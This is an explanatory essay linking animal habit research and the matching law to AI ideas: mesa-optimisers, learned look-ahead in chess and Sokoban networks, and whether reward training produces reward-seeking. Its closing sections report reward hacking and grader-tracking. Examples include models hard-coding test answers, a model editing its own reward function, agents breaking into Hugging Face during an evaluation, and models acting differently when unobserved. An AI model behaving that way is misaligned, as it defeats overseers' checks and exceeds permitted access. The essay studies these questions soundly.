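Damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, can prevent habits while leaving goal-directed action intact. In *Lesions of dorsolateral striatum preserve outcome expectancy but disrupt habit formation*, Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004) trained rats to press a lever for sugar on interval schedules, which tend to produce habits. Some rats had this damage and others had undergone a sham operation. Poisoning put both groups off the sugar to a similar degree. When tested without sugar, the sham-operated rats kept pressing, while those with the damage pressed less.

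The reverse also happens. According to *Integrating cortico-limbic-basal ganglia architectures for learning model-based and model-free navigation strategies*, researchers broadly agree that goal-directed behaviour needs the neighbouring dorsomedial striatum. Two areas at the front of the brain showed a similar division in the rats with one familiar and one unfamiliar lever. Seven rats with damage to the infralimbic cortex were goal-directed on both levers. Ten with damage to the prelimbic cortex, just above it, were insensitive to devaluation on both, including the lever they had barely learned to use.

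These results are good evidence that habit is more than a weak form of goal-directed action, but they don't show that goal-directed control is a single ability. Coutureau, Esclassan and colleagues (2012) found in *The Role of the Rat Medial Prefrontal Cortex in Adapting to Changes* that rats can adjust to a change in the link between action and outcome without the medial prefrontal cortex, which contains both areas. An animal may therefore meet one of the two criteria and fail the other.

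*Cortical areas needed for choosing actions based on desires* (Manohar and Akam, 2017) discusses six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Unlike healthy people and patients with damage elsewhere, they had trouble adjusting their behaviour when a goal changed.

### Why habits are hard to produce in people

In 2009 Tricomi and colleagues reported that they had produced habits in people in a laboratory. They trained 31 people for either one day or three to press keys for two snacks, then had them eat one of the snacks until they no longer enjoyed it. Those trained for three days kept pressing for that snack more than those trained for one day.

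De Wit and colleagues tried to produce habits in five experiments, the last two of which were attempts to repeat the 2009 result:

| What people did | Number of people | Shorter training | Longer training | How an outcome lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed pedals to avoid shocks | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials | Experimenters disconnected one electrode |
| Pressed pedals to avoid loud noises | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials | Experimenters removed one earpiece |
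| Pressed keys to earn coins | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials | Some coins now cost points |
| Pressed keys for chocolates and corn chips | 64 | About 1,900 presses | About 8,600 presses | People ate their fill of one snack |
| Pressed keys for chocolates and popcorn | 51 | About 2,100 presses | About 11,400 presses | People ate their fill of one snack |

Longer training did not reliably make people less flexible in any of the five experiments. In the shock experiment, people cut their responses to the signal for the disconnected electrode by 74% on average, and to the other signal by only 2%. The noise experiment showed a faint hint of the opposite effect, since people with 96 trials were, if anything, more flexible than those with 48.

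Perhaps the training was too short. De Wit and colleagues mention a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form a new habit. They also suggest that healthy people may form habits in these experiments but easily override them. Experiments that limit thinking time support this idea. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) note in *The evaluation of devaluation* that the same people show habits when they have to respond very quickly and act in a goal-directed way when they have longer to prepare.

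Two other teams that repeated the 2009 experiment also found no effect of longer training. But most of their participants, in both groups, kept pressing for the devalued snack, and the teams concluded that a single day was enough to form a habit. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspected that many of these people still wanted the food, since they didn't have to eat it on the spot and could save it for later. So they replaced the snacks with money and made one of the two outcomes a loss. Among 107 people, longer training again made no difference, and most stopped responding for the outcome that now cost them money. Those who carried on tended to be people for whom the devaluation had worked less well, including some who had misunderstood the instructions. The two earlier teams' data showed a similar pattern.

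This is a serious problem for inferring habits from the test, because someone who keeps working for a reward may be acting from habit or may just want the reward more than the experimenter thinks.

Later studies have had some success. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* used a phone game and found that longer training did produce habits. The people who engaged most with the game were more likely to stay goal-directed, even though they had more practice and earned more rewards. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* produced inflexible responding in a session of about an hour, but had to exclude about half the participants in one version and 30% in another.

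### Stored values and models

In 2005 Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed that the two kinds of control correspond to two ways of learning from reward. Model-free learning keeps a value for each action and adjusts it after each reward, as in temporal-difference learning. Model-based learning records what each action leads to and calculates the action's value from what those outcomes are worth now. On their account, the brain relies on whichever estimate is less uncertain. Early in training, this is the model-based estimate, because it makes better use of a few experiences. After long training, the stored values have become reliable, so the brain relies on them instead.

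Suppose a pellet is worth 1 to a rat and every press has produced one, so the stored value of pressing is 1. Poisoning then changes the worth of a pellet to −1. A model-based rat works out that pressing leads to a pellet, gives pressing a value of −1 and stops. A model-free rat still has a stored value of 1. If each outcome moves that value a tenth of the way towards what the rat just received, three presses that produce nothing lower it to 0.9, 0.81 and then 0.73. The value would fall just as fast in a model-free rat that still liked pellets, so the two rats would behave the same in the test. If the presses produced poisoned pellets instead, the value would fall to 0.8, 0.62 and then 0.46, and drop below zero after the seventh pellet.

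*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* simulates the same change, from a reward of 1 to −1, but gives time a larger role. Calculating a value is slower than looking one up, so once the stored values are good enough, the calculation may not be worth the delay.

Model-free learning corresponds less closely to habit in people than it does in theory. Researchers often measure model-free and model-based learning with a task in which a first choice usually leads to one place but occasionally leads to another. If a choice leads to the unusual place and a reward follows, a model-free learner tends to repeat the choice because it came before a reward, while a model-based learner tends to switch because the other choice is more likely to lead back to that place. De Wit and colleagues cite two studies in which people who learned in a more model-based way adjusted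 better to devaluation, while the strength of their model-free learning was unrelated to how well they adjusted. In an exploratory analysis of the phone game, model-free learning was even associated with goal-directed behaviour.

A rat may keep pressing a lever for spoiled food because habits don't involve values at all. On the older view, a habit is only a link from a situation to a response, strengthened by repetition. On another view, a habit is a sequence of actions, such as pressing the lever and walking to the food tray, that runs to the end once it has started. The animal may have chosen the sequence with a goal in mind without checking each step. Both views can explain the pressing, so the devaluation test alone doesn't show that the rat was using stored values.

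### How much relearning to allow

Animals can keep working for a reward they no longer want until a test gives them a chance to relearn. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats learned to press different levers in response to different signals, and then half of them came to dislike the sugar pellets they had earned. When no pellets were available, both groups chose the correct lever and pressed it about equally often. When presses earned pellets again, the rats that disliked them pressed less.

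These rats adapt to the consequences of their actions under Kenton and colleagues' definition, which applies to a policy after learning has settled, but not under the devaluation test. Both verdicts are correct, so a definition based on adaptation has to specify how much relearning it allows. If it allows none, habits don't qualify, but if it allows unlimited relearning, nearly any animal that learns from reward does. Becker's random shopper, who ignores the results of her shopping, doesn't qualify in either case.

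It makes more sense to measure this allowance by how many times the animal meets the new consequences of its action than by hours or days. A rat could spend a month in its home cage, knowing that the pellets are disgusting, and still press the lever on its return, because it needs experience of pressing and getting a bad pellet. In the example with stored values, that number was seven. The experiments with hurried people suggest adding a second allowance, for time to think before each response, since the same person can fail with little time and pass with more.

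How much relearning to allow depends on what one wants to predict. A prediction of what a rat will do the first time its food is spoiled should allow none, while a prediction of what it will be doing after a hundred spoiled pellets should allow a hundred pellets' worth.

### Dividing effort between two levers

Even unlimited relearning need not lead an animal to the most reward. In 1961 the psychologist Richard Herrnstein reported that pigeons with two keys to peck divided their pecks in roughly the same proportion as the food they got from each. This is the matching law, which *Matching Behavior as a Tradeoff Between Reward Maximization and Demands* writes as

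B₁ / (B₁ + B₂) = R₁ / (R₁ + R₂)

where B is the rate of responding on each option and R is the rate of reward from it. An animal that gets three quarters of its food from the left key should make three quarters of its pecks there. The law is only approximate. Rats in *Nucleus accumbens core lesions retard instrumental learning and performance with delayed reinforcement* favoured the better lever considerably less than it predicts, which is a common finding.

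Herrnstein and others explained matching by a process called melioration, in which an animal keeps shifting towards whichever option has the higher local rate of reward, meaning the reward from that option divided by the time spent on it. *The active time model of concurrent choice* shows that the shifting stops when the two local rates are equal, at which point the animal divides its time between the options in proportion to the rewards from each.

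Suppose a rat has two levers. The timed lever makes a pellet available once a minute, and the pellet stays available until the rat presses. The work lever delivers 2 pellets for every minute the rat spends on it. A rat that visits the timed lever once a minute, even for 3 seconds, collects every pellet from that lever.

| Seconds per minute on timed lever | Local rate on timed lever | Local rate on work lever | Total pellets per minute |
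|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 2 | 2.9 |
| 15 | 4 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 30 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 45 | 1.3 | 2 | 1.5 |

A rat that starts with 3 seconds on the timed lever gets a local rate there ten times as high as on the work lever, so it stays longer. But the extra time earns no more pellets from the timed lever and loses some from the work lever. The rat keeps shifting until it spends half its time on each. By then its total has fallen from 2.9 pellets a minute to 2.0, the same as if it never visited the timed lever. Herrnstein and Gene Heyman tested pigeons on schedules of this type in 1979 and estimated that the birds lost about 60 rewards an hour by matching.

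Like the ten drivers who kept switching to the narrow road until it was as slow as the wide one, the rat climbs a function other than the total. If x is the share of time it spends on the timed lever, the difference between the local rates is 1/x − 2, which is the slope of ln x − 2x. That function is highest at x = 0.5, where the rat settles. So the rat has an as-if objective, but an observer who assumed it was maximising food would predict the wrong behaviour.

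Defenders of maximisation reply that most evidence for matching comes from pairs of interval schedules, where matching earns the most reward or close to it. In *A Free-Operant Reward-Tracking Paradigm to Study Neural Mechanisms and Neurochemical Modulation*, rats on such schedules earned close to the maximum reward, although they deviated systematically from the matching law. This is weaker support for maximisation than it looks, because nearly any way of dividing time between the levers earns as much as matching does. If one lever makes a pellet available every minute and the other every three minutes, a rat that briefly visits both each minute gets every pellet, however it divides the rest of its time.

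A better reply is that effort matters to the animal as well as food. Pressing fast is tiring, and working out the best division of time takes mental effort. *Matching Behavior as a Tradeoff* treats matching as a compromise between getting the most reward and keeping the brain's calculations simple. That may well be right, but researchers have to measure the effort independently rather than choose values that fit the behaviour.

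Melioration also doesn't specify how far back the animal looks when it judges a local rate, and simulations in *The active time model of concurrent choice* used three different windows. A longer memory alone wouldn't help the rat with the two levers, because it would still be comparing one lever with the other. It would have to compare the totals it earns when it divides whole minutes between the levers in different ways. It could do that by slow trial and error, or by working out beforehand what each division would earn.

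## Searching among options by a represented goal

Under the strictest definition, from Hubinger and colleagues, a system is an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. The system must have several options, score them, and choose based on the scores. A rat would meet this definition if it worked out beforehand how much reward each way of dividing its time would bring, and then chose the best.

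This definition classifies systems by the algorithm they run, not by their behaviour. The noughts-and-crosses program that looks up its moves in a table isn't an optimiser, but a program that found the same moves by playing out each continuation and scoring the results would be.

Most of the five cases don't search among options by a represented goal. Becker's random shopper never compares baskets. A thermostat compares one temperature with one number and doesn't predict what heating would do. A rat that presses a lever at the sight of it doesn't consider other actions. In an auction, no part of the market stores or calculates the total gains from trade, although a trader who weighs up several bids may search in this way. A neural network may or may not run such a search. For example, training selects an image classifier's settings for low error, but the classifier itself generally doesn't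 search.

### Learned optimisers

If training produces a network that runs a search, there are two optimisers. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimiser and the network a mesa-optimiser ("mesa" being a proposed opposite of "meta"). The base objective is whatever training selects for, such as expected reward. The mesa-objective is the criterion the network uses to score its options. Programmers choose the base objective but not the mesa-objective, and a network that doesn't search has no mesa-objective.

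Such a network is possible, because engineers have built one. TreeQN, which learns from reward, searches a tree of predicted future states to help estimate how good each action is. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a flexible enough network could learn a similar procedure without anyone designing it.

Hubinger and colleagues compare this, only as an evocative analogy, to evolution, whose selection criterion is roughly how well organisms pass on their genes. Evolution produced human brains, which search for ways to get what people want. People rarely care how common their genes become, so they can use their intelligence to do things that score badly on that criterion, such as deciding not to have children.

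Sarma (2026) argues in *Agency and Architectural Limits* that maximising an objective determines everything a language model trained on human ratings does, which would rule out any distinction between the two optimisers. But the finished model can assign a probability to each possible next piece of text without predicting how anyone would rate the alternatives.

### How explicit the goal must be

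One objection is that people might not qualify as optimisers. Presumably no part of the brain holds a complete function that people then maximise. They compare a few options, and often discover what matters to them along the way. If "explicitly represented" rules this out, the definition excludes the example that Hubinger and colleagues use. It seems better to let the represented objective take any form, as long as it guides the choice. Someone who compares two flats by rent and journey time then counts as an optimiser for that choice, whether or not she optimises anything else.

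The definition also leaves out some systems that go wrong in the way Hubinger and colleagues fear. Suppose a small network is trained to open chests in mazes where the keys it needs are scarce. It may learn only to head for the nearest key, and in a maze full of keys it could keep collecting them instead of opening chests. It would be competently doing the wrong thing, like the program that walked past a blue door to a red object, but without any search. Hubinger and colleagues accept part of this point. They assume that search is enough to give a system a coherent objective, but say it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient.

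A third problem is that there is no clear line between searching and following rules. A chess program that looks ten moves ahead must still judge the final positions, perhaps by a rule that a queen is worth nine pawns. If its programmers reduce the depth to five moves, then one, then none, there is no obvious point at which it stops being an optimiser. A program that picks the action with the highest stored value is another borderline case. It compares options by their values, but there may be only two options, and it calculated the values long before choosing.

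Search is probably best treated as a matter of degree, depending on how many options a system compares and how much of each option's score it works out on the spot. The more it works out on the spot, the better it should do when its stored rules give the wrong answer.

### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control*, Demski argues that people use "optimiser" for two different clusters of things, though without precisely defining either. A selection process can try an option, see how it scores, and go back to try another. A control process gets only one attempt, and each action changes the situation it faces next. *Control vs Selection* repeats Demski's example of control, a heat-seeking missile that keeps steering towards more heat. It adds an example of selection, in which someone looks for a target with a device that can teleport them to any point and back.

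Demski objects in *Selection vs Control* that Hubinger and colleagues' definition covers only selection. This sensibly excludes bottle caps, but it also excludes much more powerful processes. For example, a missile that never compares two flight paths can still hit an aircraft that is trying to evade it.

Selection and control can also work together. A missile could carry a computer that simulates a thousand flight paths and picks the best. The missile would then select among simulated paths while controlling its one real flight. Its choice would be only as good as the simulation, because it cannot try the other paths. A system that has to act without going back can therefore search only if some part of it predicts the results of its actions.

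### What competent behaviour reveals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that anything that can reach enough different goals must, in a certain sense, contain such a predictive model. This suggests that behaviour can sometimes show that a system has one, even though a table could reproduce any finite set of behaviour.

In their theorem, an agent is a policy that receives a goal along with a record of what has happened so far, and returns an action. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal of this size, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time. Richens and colleagues also assume that:

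- The world has a finite number of states, and each can be reached from every other.
- The probabilities of moving between states never change.
- The agent sees the whole state and always has at least two actions.

Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Anyone who knows the agent's policy can then work out P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

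The proof works by offering the agent choices that amount to bets. The mouse on the ice, for example, reaches the right-hand square 75% of the times it heads there. Suppose its goal is to head right 100 times and arrive either more than k times or at most k times, and it has to commit to one of these at the start. The best choice is "more than k" if k is 74 or less, and "at most k" if k is 75 or more. An observer can therefore learn how slippery the ice is by varying k and noting where the mouse switches its choice.

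A less competent mouse may switch in slightly the wrong place, so the estimate is approximate. With P at 0.75 and δ at 0.1, the error is at most about 9 percentage points when n is 51 and 3 points when n is 501. Even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate reveals P to within about 9 points if it can do this for goals with 451 subgoals.

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure on agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to partially observed worlds and shows that the agent need only be good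 at goals that combine two subgoals.

The theorem doesn't cover agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that if every goal has to be met by the next step, even a perfect policy need not reveal anything about the probabilities.

"Contain" also has a weak meaning here. A book could list the best route between every pair of towns for every combination of closed roads. A patient reader could reconstruct the road map from it, but a driver who follows it never compares two routes. Richens and colleagues say that their theorem proves that a model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. Still, such a book would be enormous. A world with 20 states and 5 actions has 100 state-action pairs, and so 10²⁰ possible sequences of ten pairs. A fairly small network that can handle most of those sequences as goals is probably working out its answers somehow.

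The theorem does little to settle whether the agent has an objective, because the experimenter supplies a new goal each time. The agent has to respond correctly to those goals, but it doesn't need a goal of its own.

### Looking ahead in chess

To find out whether a network searches, researchers have to examine its internal workings. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues did this with Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that combines a neural network with a hand-built tree search, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). They removed the tree search, so the network had to choose each move in a single pass through its 15 layers. Even so, the network was rated above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. They then selected about 22,500 puzzles that it solved but a weaker version didn't.

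The network keeps a separate set of internal values, called activations, for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues made a small change to the board that mattered for the solution, such as removing a piece. They then copied one square's activations from the altered board into the network's calculation for the original board. If this made the network less likely to choose the right move, that square's original activations held information the network relied on to choose that move.

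One important square was where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply. On average, replacing that square's activations in one of the middle layers cut the odds of the right move by enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding the altered one and the one where the first move lands, the most influential would have lowered 50% only to about 37%.

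Jenner and colleagues also found a component that carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's square through a single number, one of about 1.5 million of its kind in the network. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting that number to zero had an effect large enough to lower a 50% probability for the correct move to 18% or less. They also trained a probe, a simple program that reads a network's activations, to predict the player's move after the first. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for probes trained on a network with random settings.

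This is strong evidence that the network looks ahead, since it represents a later move and uses it to choose the present one. But search also involves comparing several lines of play, which Jenner and colleagues didn't test. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that the network considers more than one line. The network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies a lot with the position.

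The evidence for a represented goal is weaker. The network estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss, but these experiments don't show that it uses the estimate to choose its moves. It also learned by imitating the results of an earlier network's tree searches, so it may have picked up the habits of a system that searched for wins without searching for them itself. Look-ahead doesn't always decide the move, either. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) studies puzzles on which the network "forgets" the solution, and argues that learned preferences for certain kinds of move can override what look-ahead finds.

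### Plans in a box-pushing game

Sokoban is a cleaner test, because researchers have trained networks to play it using only reward, with no planner to imitate. The player pushes boxes around a grid of walls and onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that runs its three layers three times before each move. They trained probes to read the network's prediction, for each square, of whether it would push a box off that square and in which direction. These predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some levels the arrows first followed a blocked route and then changed to a longer one that worked. When Bush and colleagues made the network wait five moves before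 acting, the arrows became more accurate during the wait, as one would expect if the network was improving its plan.

Bush and colleagues then altered the network's plans. They built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route, and 200 in which a box could. The network normally chose the short route. They added values to its activations that, according to the probes, marked the short route as "never go here" and pointed towards the long one. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route, and how often it did so after random changes of a similar size.

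| Layer altered | Player's route | Player's route, random change | Box's route | Box's route, random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

So the network acts on these plans. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how a similar network makes them. It has sets of activations that each stand for a direction. A high value on a square means that a box there will go that way. The network builds a route in four steps:

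- It marks a few squares next to the boxes and the targets.
- It extends these marks one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
- Where a route hits a wall, a negative value spreads back along it and erases it.
- If two directions compete on the same square, the stronger one suppresses the other.

When Taufeeque and colleagues erased the contents of the 59 sets of activations that hold routes, the network's success rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 sets reduced it by only 10.5%.

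Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that learned optimisers of the kind Hubinger and colleagues described now exist. The evidence that their network searches is very good, because it builds several partial routes, drops the ones that fail and chooses between the rest. It is less clear whether the network represents an objective. The route values work somewhat like a score, since targets raise them and obstacles lower them. But they don't fall as routes get longer, even though each step reduced the network's reward by 0.1 in training. The network usually takes the shorter route only because it connects to the target first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the network take the longer of two routes.

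The network's preference for short routes therefore comes from how the search runs, not from the scores. An observer who read only the scores would think it had no such preference, even though the preference is visible in its play. This is a problem for the strict definition, which assumes that the search can be separated from the objective it serves.

### Foragers

In more complex settings, the evidence for planning is weaker. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained networks to survive in a simulated landscape of 96 by 96 squares, with predators and patches of food that ran out. The networks earned reward for keeping their health, food, water and energy above half. In each new landscape, they first explored in widening loops, then went more or less directly between places they had found food. They preferred patches where they had seen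 more food and met fewer predators.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues could use a network's activations to predict its position 50 to 100 steps later better than chance. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, a 2026 article by Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan on the same work, calls this a strong indicator of planning and suggests that whether a system plans may not be a yes-or-no question.

"Strong" seems too generous, because one can often predict where a commuter will be in half an hour from where he is now, even if he is walking to the station out of habit. Unlike the Sokoban studies, this one didn't alter the supposed plans to see whether behaviour changed. The predictions were also no better than chance unless the networks were also trained to output their own position. The experiment shows that the networks carry information about where they are going, but not that they compare destinations.

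In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) looked for a represented goal more directly. They made small changes to what a trained program observed and recorded how its predictions of future reward changed. The value it predicted for food and water depended on how much it needed them, and Naderi and colleagues take this as a sign that it had learned a model of its world. But if the program had been thirsty at some times during training and not at others, it could have learned a separate value for each condition, like the table with separate entries for hungry and full.

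### Values that don't guide the choice

A system can also represent how good its options are without using that representation to choose between them. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested three openly available language models as agents in two tasks. In one, the model had to cross a small grid while seeing only the squares next to it. In the other, it had to use a simulated web shop to buy a product that matched a description. The models often got stuck alternating between the same two actions.

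Luo and colleagues trained probes to predict from a model's activations which available action was better, then compared the predictions with the model's choices. On the grid, the probe was right and the model wrong in 34% to 58% of situations, depending on the model. The model was right and the probe wrong in less than 2%. In the shop, only the probe was right in 40% to 44% of situations, and only the model was right in 8% to 13%.

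A probe may itself combine information that the model represents but never combines. Luo and colleagues checked for this partly by looking at cases where the model had to go around an obstacle, so heading straight for the goal was wrong. The probes still ranked the actions correctly, but pushing the activations in the direction that the probe read as "better" had little consistent effect on the model's choices. Those choices evidently did not depend mainly on that direction, even though it was useful for reading the values.

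Luo and colleagues got better results with a different change. They measured how activations naturally differ between better and worse actions, and added that difference to the model's activations to steer it towards the action the probe favoured. The largest model's average score in the shop rose from 0.358 to 0.452 out of 1, so the values were accurate enough to improve its decisions. But before the change, the model often failed to use them, so finding such values inside a system isn't enough to show that it has a represented objective.

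## Networks shaped by reward and networks that seek it

Luo and colleagues' language models had good estimates of which action was better but often didn't use them. Similarly, a network whose behaviour was shaped by reward can contain information about how reward works without using that information to choose what to do.

Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and that this is no reason to expect the trained policy to pursue reward. Many people had assumed that a capable policy would, and some had predicted that it would try to seize control of its reward signal.

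### How reward changes a network

In policy gradient training, reward determines how strongly training reinforces the preceding actions. The policy doesn't need to receive the reward as an input. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. While the robot does this, its network is presumably processing information about the rubbish, the robot's arm and the bin. Each press therefore strengthens computations such as "if there is rubbish in the middle of the view, grab it". The robot will then pick up rubbish in other rooms too, whether or not anyone there has a button.

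If the robot finds out what the button does, it could press the button itself. It would do so only if something in it already favoured button presses, and its training has instead strengthened computations about rubbish. Turner adds that a capable robot that cared about rubbish would have a reason to avoid the button, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons and the rubbish would stay on the floor.

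Turner accepts that a system can come to seek reward. If someone eats a pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be, the reward strengthens that thought along with the others. But he sees no general reason why a system should have such thoughts early in training. If the robot works in a blue room, it could just as easily act on the thought that binning rubbish leads to blue walls, yet nobody expects it to come to seek blue walls.

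To make the claim testable, Turner defines a reward optimiser by its choices. Besides getting a lot of reward, it must reliably prefer reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. One could test the robot by offering it a choice between a button press with the rubbish still on the floor and a clean floor with no press. The definition doesn't require a search or an explicit representation of reward, so it is looser than Hubinger and colleagues' definition. In ordinary training, the press and the clean floor always come together, so one can't tell from the robot's training record which it would choose.

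Turner also argues that reward is usually a poor guide to what anyone values. Developers often give a robot extra reward for moving towards the bin because this speeds up learning, even though nobody values the robot being near the bin. This is compatible with Bowling and colleagues' theorem, which shows which goals a reward could express, because Turner is describing what developers use reward for.

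### What selection for reward also selects

Training that keeps whatever gets the most reward need not produce a network that seeks reward. Turner argues that selection for reward is equally selection for anything that always accompanies it. If the goal is the only red object around, for instance, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. If selection for reward had to produce reward-seeking, then by the same reasoning natural selection should have produced people who want above all to spread their genes, which it has not.

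A trait can spread even if it only sometimes accompanies reward. Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are correct and receive a reward of 1, while the other half receive nothing. Of the correct answers, 60% are polite, compared with 40% of the wrong ones. If training makes answers more common in proportion to their reward, only the correct ones remain, and the share of polite answers rises from 50% to 60% although nobody rewarded politeness. George Price's equation gives the same rise of 0.1, calculated as the covariance between politeness and reward (0.05) divided by the average reward (0.5).

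*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a simulation of this effect. The policy was a table of probabilities, and its reward depended only on the quality of each action. During training, a trait correlated with high quality became more common and a trait correlated with low quality became rarer. The Price equation tracked both changes closely. A trait couldn't spread if none of the available actions had it.

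These points show that we can't infer that a trained policy seeks reward just because training selects for reward, but they don't make reward-seeking unlikely. A policy that pursues reward may earn as much in training as one that pursues the task, so selection alone doesn't favour either.

### Convergence proofs and programs that plan

Some learning methods have been proven to converge on the policy that earns the most reward. Value iteration, for example, repeatedly updates the value of each state from the values of the states it leads to, so a large reward gradually raises the value of distant states. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1,000 that arrives on the tenth step adds 387 to the value of the starting point. If no alternative is worth as much, the final policy leads to that reward.

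Turner replies that such a proof would also imply that a learning algorithm could force someone to cross the world to take a very rewarding drug. This doesn't happen to people because they never try most of the actions available to them. Nor does any AI system that learns in the real world, where trying everything even once would soon destroy it. This is a good answer for robots, but it is weaker for programs in small simulated worlds, which can try everything many times. A table of values that had converged in such a world would pass Turner's test for a reward optimiser.

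Programs that plan are a harder case, because some of them calculate expected reward as they act. MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, learns to predict the rewards that follow its moves and uses those predictions to search ahead. If it predicts a total of 3 from one line of play and 5 from another, it will generally choose the second, and a change in its predictions can change its choice without any new reinforcement. The writer Gwern Branwen has cited planning programs as counterexamples to Turner's claim. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which give a policy no model to plan with.

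Even a planner must rely on its own predictions to pursue reward. If the rubbish-collecting robot planned ahead, it would base its predictions on experience in which binning rubbish preceded reward. It might give a high score to a clean floor and no particular score to holding the button, which it has never done. Such a planner represents an objective, but that objective could still differ from the signal that trained it.

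The most important reply today is that capable models can know about reward before they are trained with it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) argues that training by reward tends to produce models that track their grader, the automated process that scores their answers, because working out what the grader rewards is useful on almost any task. In 2022 Turner doubted that models would learn to think this way, because a system at the start of training wouldn't know what reward was. He has since conceded that this overlooked how language models learn. They have already read a great deal about reward, so they may think about it from the first task, and training can then strengthen the habit.

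### Reward hacking

Language models often cheat on coding tasks, for instance by writing a program that contains the answers to the tests instead of one that calculates them. Developers call this reward hacking, and many readers took it as evidence against Turner's essay. He answered in a later post that the term covers both finding an unintended way to score well, as when a model writes test answers into its program, and acting on the reward signal itself, as when a model overwrites its own reward function. His essay was about the second kind. Nearly all the observed cases are of the first kind. In a 2024 Anthropic experiment that gradually led a model towards editing its own reward function, the model did so in far fewer than 1% of trials.

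Turner also warns against relying on what models write in their reasoning. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" might want reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. It might also only mean that it wants to do well, or it might be imitating stories about AI.

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, separates reward hacking from reward-seeking in another way. Meinke, who worked on the paper with Højmark, defines hacking by what the model does and seeking by how it decides. A model can do either without the other:

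| | Reasons about what will earn reward | Doesn't reason about reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Acts as its designers intended** | Leaves the test answers alone because a grader would probably notice | Solves the coding task in the ordinary way |
| **Acts in an unintended way** | Copies in the test answers because this should score higher | A boat in a racing game goes round in circles collecting points |

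The boat's program has no concept of a grader, so it circled only because training had reinforced circling. Meinke thinks today's language models, by contrast, are mostly reward-seekers. This need not contradict Turner, because the two use different standards. Meinke counts a model as a reward-seeker if it tries to please any overseer it imagines, even if it isn't thinking about a reward signal. A model could do this all the time without wanting to overwrite a number in a computer's memory.

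The broader notion still matters for prediction. A model that behaves well because it expects a grader may behave differently when it expects none, or expects one that it can fool. Meinke gives an example from July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Almost certainly nobody had rewarded such a break-in during training, so Meinke infers that it came from a general pursuit of high scores. That is plausible, but training could also have reinforced a general habit of looking for ways around obstacles, which might have had the same result.

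### When reward-seeking should emerge

If reward-seeking and ordinary competence can earn the same reward, something else must determine which one training produces. In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model as a way of thinking about this. Its basic unit is the cognitive pattern, a computation inside the system that influences its actions, perhaps only in certain contexts. One of the robot's patterns is to grab any rubbish in the middle of its view. A pattern's influence is how much the system's actions depend on it, and patterns that go with high reward gain influence during training. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) recommends describing language models this way because it may reflect how training changes them more closely than talk of a single goal does.

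How fast a pattern spreads depends on how common it already is. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for the push that a behaviour receives from each batch of training:

push = k × share of attempts that show the behaviour × their average advantage

The advantage is how far those attempts score above the average for the same task, and k is a constant that depends on the training set-up. A behaviour that appears in 1% of attempts with an advantage of 1 gets the same push as one that appears in half of them with an advantage of 0.02. So a rare behaviour can score far above average and still spread slowly at first. For language models, combining starting frequency with advantage gave better predictions than starting frequency alone.

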